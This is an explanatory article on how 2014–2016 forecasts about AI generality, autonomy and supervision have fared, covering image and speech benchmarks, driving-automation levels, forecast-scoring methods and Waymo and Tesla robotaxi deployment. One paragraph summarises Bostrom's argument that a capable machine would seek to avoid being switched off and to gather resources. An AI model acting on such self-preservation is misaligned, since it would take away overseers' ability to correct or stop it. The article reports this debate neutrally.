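# How Well Claims About AI Autonomy From 2014–2016 Have Held Up

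## What experts and the press said about AI in 2014–2016

Between 2014 and 2016, artificial intelligence (AI) became a news topic as well as a research field. Neural networks, a method with a long and mostly disappointing history, began to beat older methods at one task after another, and technology companies invested heavily in them. Scientists, company heads, officials and journalists predicted how many kinds of task a single system would come to handle, how far it would act on its own, and how much human supervision it would still need. Some gave dates, and many of those dates had passed by December 2026, so the claims can be checked against events.

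### What AI could do at the time

Most of the progress came from deep learning. A deep network has layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes it on. In an image-recognition network, the first layer detects simple patterns, the next detects patterns among those, and so on, sometimes through more than 100 layers. This explanation comes from *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council in the Obama White House.

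Image recognition was a prominent example of AI progress. In the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, every team trained its program on the same 1.2 million or so photographs in 1,000 categories and then tested it on new ones. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 3.57% in 2015, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The reported human error rate of 5.1% comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and is the score of one expert annotator on 1,500 images. A second annotator got about 12% wrong. On a sample of 204 images, human error dropped to 2.4% when an answer counted as correct if either person had it, against 4.9% for that year's winning program. So "human level" could mean several things. In *Delving Deep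 into Rectifiers* (2015), a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the 5.1% human figure, but added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

Researchers also disagreed about whether machines had matched people at transcribing speech. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system made errors on 5.8% of the words in recorded telephone calls between new acquaintances, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%. Within months, researchers at IBM published *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They asked expert transcribers for high-quality work, found a lower human error rate than Microsoft had, and concluded that machines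 had not reached parity.

The most famous results came from games. In February 2015 DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, published a program that learned 49 Atari video games from nothing but the pixels on the screen and the score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for comparing it with a professional games tester:

100 × (program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

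A score of zero means the program played no better than random, and 100 means it matched the tester. Across the whole set of games, it played about as well as the tester. DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a new network for each. A year later, in March 2016, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts had thought that level of play was at least ten years away.

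*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a Stanford panel's report for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, described Google's test cars as completely autonomous, with no human input needed. The cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles by then, but normally with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who was ready to take over. Tesla had also sent its customers a software update that let the car steer itself while the driver stayed alert.

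Each of these systems did one job. AlphaGo, for example, could not transcribe a telephone call. The Stanford panel wrote that every application took years of research and its own careful construction, and that no "general purpose" AI existed. The council in Washington made the usual distinction between narrow AI, which handles a specific area such as translation or a strategy game, and general AI, a hypothetical future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. It added that nobody had managed to extend a narrow solution into a general one because each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods.

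### Generality, autonomy and supervision

Claims from these years often conflate generality, autonomy and supervision. Generality is the range of tasks one AI system can do without anyone rebuilding it for each one. Autonomy is the extent to which a system carries out a task without a person making its decisions. Supervision is the human monitoring, advice, approval or correction a system needs while it works.

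A chess engine has plenty of autonomy but almost no generality: it chooses its moves without human help and can do nothing else. Facebook's M, an assistant that the company began testing inside its Messenger app in August 2015, was close to the reverse. Users could ask it to book a table, sort out a bill or find a present, and it seemed able to manage nearly anything. Much of that ability came from Facebook's staff, who supervised M constantly and either checked the software's replies or did the job themselves. Users could not tell from the chat which had happened. Researchers called such arrangements "human computation", and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel listed it among the active research areas of 2016. In human computation, software makes automated calls to people for the parts of a problem that computers cannot solve well.

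A system can also be highly autonomous and highly supervised at the same time. A self-driving car may make every decision for an hour while a safety driver watches without touching the controls. The National Science and Technology Council defined autonomy as operating and adapting to changing circumstances "with reduced or without human control". This blurs autonomy with lack of supervision, since a car could meet the definition with an attentive human in the seat or with the seat empty. The council distinguished autonomy from automation, which occurs whenever a machine does work that a person might have done before, however little the machine decides.

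"Supervised learning" is also distinct from supervision, despite its name. It means training a program on examples that people have already labelled with the right answers. In the council's example, a company wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. It collects past attempts, each labelled fraudulent or honest, and sets some aside as a test. A training algorithm uses the rest to adjust the model's internal numbers, which may run to many millions, until the model's answers fit the labels well. The company then checks the model on the attempts it set aside. Once in service, the model can flag suspicious log-ins with nobody watching. People do the work of supervised learning before the system starts its job, while supervision happens during the job, so a program trained on a great many human labels can still run without supervision.

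Cars acquired a scale of their own. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, published it in January 2014.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to correct |
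| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May look away, but takes over on request |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The steps from Level 2 to Level 4 reduce human supervision. At Level 3 the person no longer has to watch the road, and at Level 4 the person no longer has to be ready to take over. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 expands the conditions in which the car can drive itself, since a Level 4 taxi may need no driver but work only in one district or in dry weather. Tesla's 2015 software was at Level 2.

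"Level 4" in a 2015 newspaper article may refer to either SAE's scale or the US road safety agency's. The agency's scale, issued in 2013, ended at Level 4, which meant a car that drives itself for the whole trip. The agency did not switch to SAE's scale until September 2016.

### Who was making the claims

The best-known dispute of the period was about hypothetical machines. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, framed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. If such a machine could also improve its own design, it might quickly become more capable than its makers, so they would need to work out how to control it before that happened. The argument is conditional and does not depend on general AI being near.

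Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave a more technical reason for worry. He argued that a machine pursuing an objective, even without malice, will often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme, and that people who care about one of those things may badly dislike the result.

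Several prominent researchers thought these warnings were premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared such worries in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, founder of the robot maker Rethink Robotics, said people were mistaking real progress on one narrow aspect of AI for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own, which he thought was far harder to achieve. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that the warnings confused intelligence with autonomy, and that being very capable does not give a program goals of its own.

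Neither side disputed that the systems of the day were narrow. Much of the disagreement was about when to start work on a danger that might be decades away. A distant date did little to settle this, because Ng could treat it as a reason to wait and Russell could treat it as time to do the work. Etzioni's objection was more fundamental, because if he was right, the danger would never arrive. Russell would answer that a program with a badly chosen objective and the means to pursue it can do harm even if it has no wants of its own.

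Companies talked about their AI products. Google's head, Sundar Pichai, said in 2016 that machine learning was changing how the company did everything, from search to advertising to YouTube. Ginni Rometty of IBM spoke of betting the company on AI. The National Science and Technology Council cited both as typical of the industry. Carmakers and technology firms went further and predicted the years when self-driving cars would arrive. These speakers knew more about their own systems than outsiders did, but they also had reason to impress customers and investors.

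Journalists made few forecasts of their own and mostly reported shortened versions of other people's. The BBC's headline on the Hawking interview referred to artificial intelligence ending mankind but left out the word "full", although Hawking had limited his warning to full artificial intelligence. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel contrasted its findings with what it called "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press" and found no cause to see AI as an imminent threat to humankind. The panel did not specify in that passage which predictions it meant, and some of the most alarming ones in print had come from scientists and company heads.

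### The making of the two official reports

The Stanford report grew out of group discussions about the long-term effects of AI that Eric Horvitz, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, organized in 2008 and 2009. The response led to a permanent project at Stanford, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began in late 2014 and convenes a new panel every five years. Its third report came out in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

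A standing committee under Barbara Grosz wrote the first panel's brief in the summer of 2015 and chose Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, to lead the panel. Its 17 members came from universities and company laboratories, and a few worked in law, political science or economics. They chose their topics in online meetings, drafted several sections in one day in February 2016, and published their report in September. The brief was deliberately limited to everyday life in a typical North American city up to 2030, in eight areas that included transport, healthcare, education and work. The panel left out military uses. In each area, the members looked back about fifteen years and ahead about fifteen.

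The panel aimed for a moderate position and gave little weight to views it considered too hopeful or too gloomy. Its membership leaned the same way. It included Brooks, Etzioni and Astro Teller, who ran X, the laboratory where Google was developing its self-driving cars, but not Bostrom, Hawking, Musk or Russell. The report is therefore good evidence of what well-placed researchers thought, but weaker evidence of the range of opinion. The standing committee invited later readers to check the report, which it hoped would be useful "for both its failures and successes" in prediction.

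The White House report had the different purpose of advising federal agencies. A subcommittee on machine learning and AI prepared it in about five months. The subcommittee was set up in May 2016 and had members from across the government. Between 24 May and 7 July, officials held five public workshops with universities and other partners in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and a public call for comments drew 161 responses. The parent committee reviewed and agreed with the text, and the report appeared on 12 October.

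The council described one camp that feared advanced AI and another that was hopeful about it, but named nobody in either. It agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was decades away. Its main argument, meant to hold whichever camp was right, was that the best way to prepare for long-term dangers was to address present problems of security, privacy and safety while funding longer-term research, nearly all of which a government would want to do anyway. It concluded that long-term fears should have little influence on current policy. This argument depends on the dangers being far enough away for present work to become useful against them in time. The council referred readers to the Stanford report, published about six weeks earlier, for a fuller history of the field, so where the two documents agree, they do not count as two independent opinions.

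## How to choose old claims and mark them

The Stanford panel and the White House council wrote their reports in 2016, before anyone could know which passages would hold up. By contrast, most of the quotations that people still repeat from 2014–2016 have survived because someone later found them foolish or prescient, so they cannot show how often forecasters were right. A fair check needs claims chosen without regard to how they turned out, and marking rules written before the marker looks up what happened.

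### Choosing the claims

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) shows the problem with the usual kind of list, which includes only failures. It has 44 claims by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025. Each failed claim was included if a well-known person made it, events could prove it wrong, its deadline had passed by 28 August 2026, and someone had published a later assessment. Elon Musk has six entries, more than anyone else, but the list doesn't count the dated claims he got right, so he could have missed six out of seven or six out of sixty. A forecaster who missed four of ten claims would have more entries than one who missed all three of theirs, and so would look worse despite having the better record.

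The list is also a poor guide to the direction of error. In 42 of the 44 cases, the forecaster expected too much too soon. Some of that tendency is probably real, but the entry rule adds to it. If someone said in 2015 that a thing would not happen before 2035, and it happened in 2022, the forecast was clearly wrong. But a strict reading of the rule excludes that forecast because 2035 has not arrived.

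It is better to start from whole documents and surveys and mark every claim in them, including the dull ones. In a survey, cautious answers count as much as striking ones. If that isn't possible, a marker can use a collection of claims that someone compiled before the predicted dates. On 27 March 2017, Rodney Brooks, the robot maker who sat on the Stanford panel, took a snapshot of about twenty published forecasts for driverless cars, and he has checked them ever since (*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, 2021). Most came from company executives, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary engineers thought, but the outcomes cannot have influenced whose forecasts he included.

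Marking every claim also has problems. Vague claims have to stay in the count, because a document with three correct forecasts and thirty vague ones has not done well. The outcomes of claims in the same document may also be linked. On 1 January 2018 Brooks posted 43 dated predictions about cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. Three were about flying cars: when a rich American could buy one, when they would make up 0.01% of American cars, and when they would reach 0.1%. If nobody can buy a flying car, all three turn out the same way, so they are roughly one test.

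Brooks's list came too late to count among the claims of 2014–2016, but it is good for practice because he tried hard to be precise and promised to mark his predictions in public every January until 2050.

### Restating a claim

The next step is to rewrite each claim as an event, a place, a scale and a deadline. One of Brooks's predictions becomes "driverless taxi services (event) in 50 (scale) of the 100 biggest US cities (place), not before 2028 (deadline)". Rewriting a claim this way often shows that a part is missing. If the speaker clearly implied a deadline, the marker can use it. Keenable's list includes a claim by Andrew Ng about the "near future". The compilers concede that it is harder to test than a dated robotaxi launch, and anyone who marks it has to invent the deadline.

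Careless restatement can also replace one claim with another. Keenable counts Brooks among the pessimists for predicting that the era of deep learning would end by 2020. Brooks actually predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories saying the era was over. Such stories could appear even if deep learning continued, and in a reply under the post Brooks wrote that he expected the hype to burst and the techniques to stay.

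Even an author's own later copies of a claim can differ from the original. In his original post, Brooks predicted that the first limited driverless taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2022. The tables in his 2025 and 2026 scorecards give 2021, although he writes there that he has not altered the text of those columns. The discrepancy may be a copying error, but it is a reason to take the wording from the first publication.

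### Feasible or deployed

Many claims do not specify whether something will be feasible, meaning that a well-resourced laboratory could do it, or deployed, meaning that it is in ordinary use. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself, with people on board, along 20 kilometres of public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. A 1980 forecast that a van would be able to do this by 1990 would have been right, but a forecast that such vans would be in everyday use by then would have been wrong by decades.

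The gap can be wide even when no technical obstacle remains. By 1996 engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, because the old one was going to run out of addresses. At the end of 2017 the share of traffic using it ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the type of traffic. Brooks admits that, by his own rules of thumb, everyone would have been using it by about 2010. Research adds an earlier delay. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that it takes ten to twenty years to get from a new idea to a really solid laboratory demonstration.

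The best claims separate the stages. Brooks gave three dates for a robot that can find its way around almost any American home: no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. When a claim doesn't separate the stages, the verb is often the best clue. "Will be able to" suggests the claim is about what is feasible, while "customers will" suggests it is about what is deployed. If the wording fits both, it is most honest to mark the claim both ways and report both results.

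### Giving the mark

Each claim then gets one of five marks: right, too early, too late, open or unmarkable. "Too early" and "too late" describe the date in the claim, so a forecast of 2018 for something that arrived in 2024 is marked "too early". The mark depends on the form of the claim as well as on what happened.

| Form of the claim | The event came before year X | Year X passed without the event | Year X is still ahead and nothing has happened |
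|---|---|---|---|
| "By year X" | Right | Too early | Open |
| "Not before year X" | Too late | Right | Open |
| "Around year X" | Too late, if well before | Too early, once X is well past | Open |

An "around year X" claim is right if the event falls within a margin of X that the marker set in advance. A claim is unmarkable if no outcome could count against it. Brooks came close to marking one of his own claims unmarkable. He predicted that venture capitalists would not realize before 2021 that a good investment needed more than deep learning added to an existing business, and he noted beside it that there would be no way to know exactly when this changed.

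In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), Brooks used colours that closely match the marks: green for accurate, red for too pessimistic (too late) and blue for too optimistic (too early). He also reserved a paler blue for "not before" claims that were right but whose event still had not happened years after the stated date. Such a claim has not failed, but it may show that its author expected faster progress than occurred.

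### Scoring probabilities

Marks treat a confident miss and a hesitant miss alike. If the forecaster gave a probability, the Brier score can tell them apart. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between each probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

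If three forecasts are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and only the first event happens, the squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Their average, 0.09, is the score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and always wrong scores 1. Most of the penalty in the example comes from the 0.5 forecast, the least informative of the three.

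One outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was sensible. *Self-driving car bets* (2023) gives an example from the car industry, a 30% chance by July 2023, which people working in the field had tended to think too high. If the event doesn't happen, that forecast scores 0.09 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, where lower is better. But the 30% forecast could still have been right, because an event with a true chance of 30% fails to happen seven times in ten. It takes many forecasts to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. A related problem arises in Keenable's list, which marks Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, only on the early end of the range of probabilities he gave.

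Most claims from 2014–2016 include no stated probability. Someone who said that something "will" happen by 2020 might have meant 70% or 99%. To compute a Brier score, the marker has to assume a probability, and that assumption can affect the scores more than the difference between two forecasters does. The table gives the scores for two people who each made ten claims without stated probabilities.

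| Assumed probability | 4 of 10 claims right | 9 of 10 claims right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

The weaker forecaster's score gets worse with each step up in assumed confidence. A rival with a score of 0.40 would beat him if the marker assumed a confidence of 0.9 but lose to him at 0.7. The stronger forecaster does best at 0.9, the share of claims he got right. A ranking that depends on one assumed value is weak evidence, so the marker should try at least two values and rely on the ranking only if it stays the same.

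### Measuring errors in timing

The Brier score ignores how late an event was. A forecast for 2018 gets the same penalty whether the event came in 2019 or has not come yet. The timing ratio fills this gap:

timing ratio = years the event actually took / years the forecaster gave it

The ratio is the actual time divided by the predicted time, both counted from the day of the forecast. A ratio above 1 means the event took longer than predicted. In April 2011, SpaceX announced its Falcon Heavy rocket and expected a first flight in 2013, about two years away. The rocket first flew in February 2018, after nearly seven years, for a ratio of about 3.5.

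If the event has not happened, the ratio is a minimum that grows every year. In 2010 the target date for moving all internet traffic to IPv6 was 2012. According to Brooks (2025), the old system still carried over half of the traffic in 2024. By then fourteen years had passed against a forecast of two, so the ratio was at least 7. A table that leaves out such cases will make forecasters look better than they were, because it drops the worst delays.

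The same delay produces a larger ratio on a shorter forecast. A two-year delay gives a ratio of 3 on a one-year forecast but only 1.1 on a twenty-year forecast, so the marker should compare forecasts of similar length. Averaging the ratios can also mislead. Ratios of 4 and 0.25 are equal errors in opposite directions, but their ordinary average is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests a strong lean towards optimism. The geometric mean, which is 1 for these two, is safer, as is the median of a larger set.

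### Why "not before" claims are easy

Most specific new things do not happen in any given year, so a prediction that something will not happen soon is likely to be right. Brooks's table on cars has 18 rows, and 17 of them give only a "not before" date, counting those labelled "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. The exception is a prediction that some major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. On the other 17 rows, someone who believed that nothing about cars would ever change would do at least as well as Brooks.

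A correct "not before" prediction may be weak evidence that the forecaster foresaw what would happen. In 2018 Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some readers took offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction is on course to be marked right, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) Brooks described himself as having been an extreme optimist. He also predicted that no motorway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. He wrote that this was technically correct, but that he had expected driverless cars to reach the motorway through such lanes, and nobody seemed to be building them.

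A prediction that gives both an earliest and a latest date is riskier than one that gives only one of them, so it is better evidence when correct. Brooks predicted that an American rocket would next carry people into orbit no earlier than 2019 and no later than 2021, and SpaceX did it in 2020. He also predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, which took off in 2023, as fulfilling this. That success is weaker evidence because language models are themselves deep networks, and he had predicted something beyond deep learning.

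A baseline is the score of a simple rule that needs no expertise, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue". It helps show how much a forecaster gained from easy questions. If nine of ten "not before" claims hold, a forecaster who gave each of them 90% gets a Brier score of 0.09, where 0 is perfect. Someone who was certain every time that nothing would happen scores 0.10, so nearly all of the forecaster's success came from the choice of questions.

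The same comparison favours the forecaster in the earlier example of three forecasts, where one of the three events happened. A baseline that gave each event a probability of one third would have scored about 0.22. The forecaster scored 0.09, which is roughly 60% less error. This baseline is hard to beat because it uses the share of events that happened, which nobody knows in advance. A fair baseline uses only what people could have known when they made the forecast.

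### A disputed case: Brooks's driverless taxi

Whether one of Brooks's 2018 predictions has failed depends on whether "driverless" rules out remote help from people. He wrote that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off would run in a major US city before 2032, even in a restricted area. By 2024 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. It has since spread to 14 cities, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Its cars can ask people elsewhere for advice when they get stuck.

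| What the service must have | Position in December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the car but passengers | Waymo has done it in San Francisco since 2024 | Too late |
| Nobody advising from afar either | No US service does it, and 2032 is still ahead | Open |
| No geographic limit | No US service does it, and 2032 is still ahead | Open |

Of the three rules, the one against geographic limits is the easiest to reject, because Brooks's wording allowed for a restricted area. That leaves a choice between the other two.

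Brooks still claims that he was accurate. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted, but eight years early. He gave it a new mark, "hemming and hawing", for cases where an event seems to have happened but people behind the scenes do part of the work. He explained why in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. When companies promised driverless taxis, he argued, they meant cars that would drive themselves, but Waymo relies on three groups of people: agents whom passengers can call, staff who can send the car commands such as telling it to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go out to shut a door left open. He has also argued that the whole economic case for such taxis was saving the cost of a driver, and that remote staff add some of that cost back.

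Critics reply that Brooks changed the test after the event. In January 2026 a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering", citing his 2018 prediction about home robots. Brooks had refused to count small four-legged robots, partly because they were unsafe around children, but the prediction did not mention children. Others defended him. One said a robot that scrambles over clutter is not navigating around it. Another accused the self-driving companies of rules lawyering, because the returns to manual control that they must report in California leave out remote help. The commenters are anonymous, but readers can check their arguments against what Brooks wrote.

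The strongest version of the charge, that he invented the objection to remote staff in 2025, is false. On 1 January 2019, well before Waymo's San Francisco service, he wrote that "truly" driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". He rejected Waymo's earlier service in Chandler, Arizona, on similar grounds in 2020 and 2021. But his 2019 comment was about people operating a car, and most of the present argument is over whether giving a car advice counts as operating it.

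Brooks's original post gives him less support. In it he carefully defined a flying car as something a person could drive anywhere a car can go, so he can fairly dismiss the electric helicopters that companies now sell under that name. He gave no such definition of a driverless taxi. Where he touched on the question, he treated an empty car as the important step. He wrote that Waymo had just put unoccupied cars on the roads of Phoenix, and he passed on a joke that these were the first "driverless driverless cars".

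In 2026 he added that everyone in 2018 had taken "self-driving" to mean Level 4 on SAE's scale, and that a car that calls remote staff for help falls short of it. Specialists disagree on that last point. Bryant Walker Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the level depends on what the car does while it waits for an answer. It is at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or brings itself to a safe state, and arguably at Level 3 if it stops in a live lane where a human driver would not. Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the car may drop to Level 2 while it waits. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the remote staff to air traffic controllers, because the car does not have to follow their guidance.

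Brooks has two better defences in his 2018 text. The first is the word "arbitrary". After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house. This is a fair but small point. For the more limited service in his table, he had imagined marked stops like those for buses, and a car that pulls over half a block away is much closer to an ordinary taxi than to a service with marked stops. The second defence is his statement that the predictions were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. In January 2026 he put Waymo's yearly revenue at about $350 million, but revenue alone does not show whether the service can cover its costs. If it cannot, he would have a stronger case than the one he makes about remote advice.

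The best mark for Brooks's prediction, as worded in 2018, is "too late", with a note that a stricter reading leaves it open. It can't be marked right on any reading yet, because the strict version could still fail before 2032. The choice of reading has a large effect on the score. If Brooks was 90% sure, a failed prediction gives him a Brier penalty of 0.81, while the strict reading would give him only 0.01 if remote staff were still at work when 2032 arrived. On the looser reading, the event took six years and he had allowed at least fourteen, so the timing ratio is at most 0.43.

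He has been quicker to close other predictions. In mid-2026 he settled seven whose dates ran from 2026 to 2028, six of them in his own favour. He judged that he had been too optimistic in the seventh, which was that tourists would be making weekly flights to the edge of space by 2026. One of the six was that there would be no driverless taxis in 50 of the biggest US cities before 2028. For that one he agreed to count services with remote staff, which he will not do for the 2032 prediction. He was open about this concession, and it made the prediction harder to win, but he still expected to win it when he made the concession.

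Brooks reasoned that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a year. By September it was in 14. In October, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) cited a report that the company aims to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Many of those cars may go to cities Waymo already serves, and reaching 50 cities would mean adding 36 in 16 months, which is a lot, so Brooks will probably be right. The mark stays open until the end of 2027.

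## Self-driving cars: promised dates and what happened

Self-driving cars are a good place to start checking the claims, because most of the optimists named years that have now passed. Sceptics also gave dates, but these were usually more distant, so it takes longer to find out whether they were wrong.

### How driverless taxis arrived

In October 2015 Google let Steve Mahan, who is blind, ride alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas, in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The ride showed that a car could drive a chosen route without a driver, but an ordinary service took much longer. Google turned the project into a company called Waymo at the end of 2016, and in November 2017 Waymo began running cars with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It launched a paid taxi service there in December 2018 but kept safety drivers in almost all the cars. The general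 public in the area could not hail a car without a safety driver until October 2020. The project had begun about eleven years earlier, in 2009, according to *Dmitri Dolgov*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with Waymo's technology chief.

Other companies gave up on developing their own self-driving cars. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Arizona even though a safety driver was on board. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own in April 2021.

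Optimism about self-driving cars had faded by October 2022, when Bloomberg Businessweek published Max Chafkin's article *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. His main source, Anthony Levandowski, an early leader of Google's project, guessed that the entire industry's revenue was closer to zero than to $1 million. Later events seemed to support Chafkin. That same month, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024.

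Chafkin was right about most of the companies but wrong about the technology. "Going nowhere" has no date, so it can't be marked under strict rules, but it failed badly as a forecast for the next few years. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from the state regulator's data that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. The growth has been uneven. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July, and its rides for the whole third quarter were 3% below the second quarter's. Its cars also drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier.

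Access varied across Waymo's 14 cities in September 2026. Compton described a gradual start in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up for access. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could use the app from 14 October. Later that month, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Most of the cars were still in a few places. Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), put more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, together around 70% of the fleet. Several of the newest cities had only dozens.

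Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week nationally in the second quarter of 2026 and had reached a total of 271.3 million since 2020, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000. Driverless taxis are now in ordinary use in parts of some cities, but they make up a negligible share of driving.

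### Where Tesla stands

Tesla instead sold driver assistance to ordinary customers and tried to improve the software until nobody needed to watch it. In June 2025 it started a small taxi service in Austin with an employee in each car as a monitor, and in January 2026 it began offering the public rides without one. Expansion was slow at first. Musk had planned a fleet of 500 by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 only about 20 cars were running without monitors, all in Austin, according to 刘's *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (2026). He had also said in 2025 that the service would be available to half the US population by the end of that year. By July 2026 Tesla's paying customers had travelled 380,000 miles without a monitor, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

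The pace then picked up sharply. Tesla announced on 3 September that it had passed one million such miles (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By late October its best weekly total was 558,000. Musk declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", because Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles in Austin in one week against Waymo's 406,000. Lambert points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's latest week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June, and that Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla nationwide.

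In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321. The Chinese technology site IT之家 cautions in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) that a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers. About half of Tesla's vehicles were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, which joined the service in September. By early December Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas and were due to start in Miami on December 10.

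On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not specify whether the total included miles with a monitor. Even if Tesla had matched its best week in every week from early September to mid-October, it would have had only about 4.6 million miles without monitors by mid-October. To reach 10 million by the announcement, it would then have needed to average about 840,000 a week, about 50% more than in its best week. This is possible with a growing fleet, but the total probably includes supervised miles.

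Tesla runs an unsupervised service, but it is less than a year old and operates mostly in Texas and Florida. The product Tesla sells to private owners is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

### What the companies promised

Musk's estimates got shorter over the period. In about September 2014 he thought the technology for a fully autonomous car was five or six years away. In October 2015 he put it at about three years, and that December he told Kirsten Korosec that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years" (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). He meant a car that could make a whole trip on its own, with less chance of an accident than a human driver. He told her he expected regulators to need another year, and five or more in some places.

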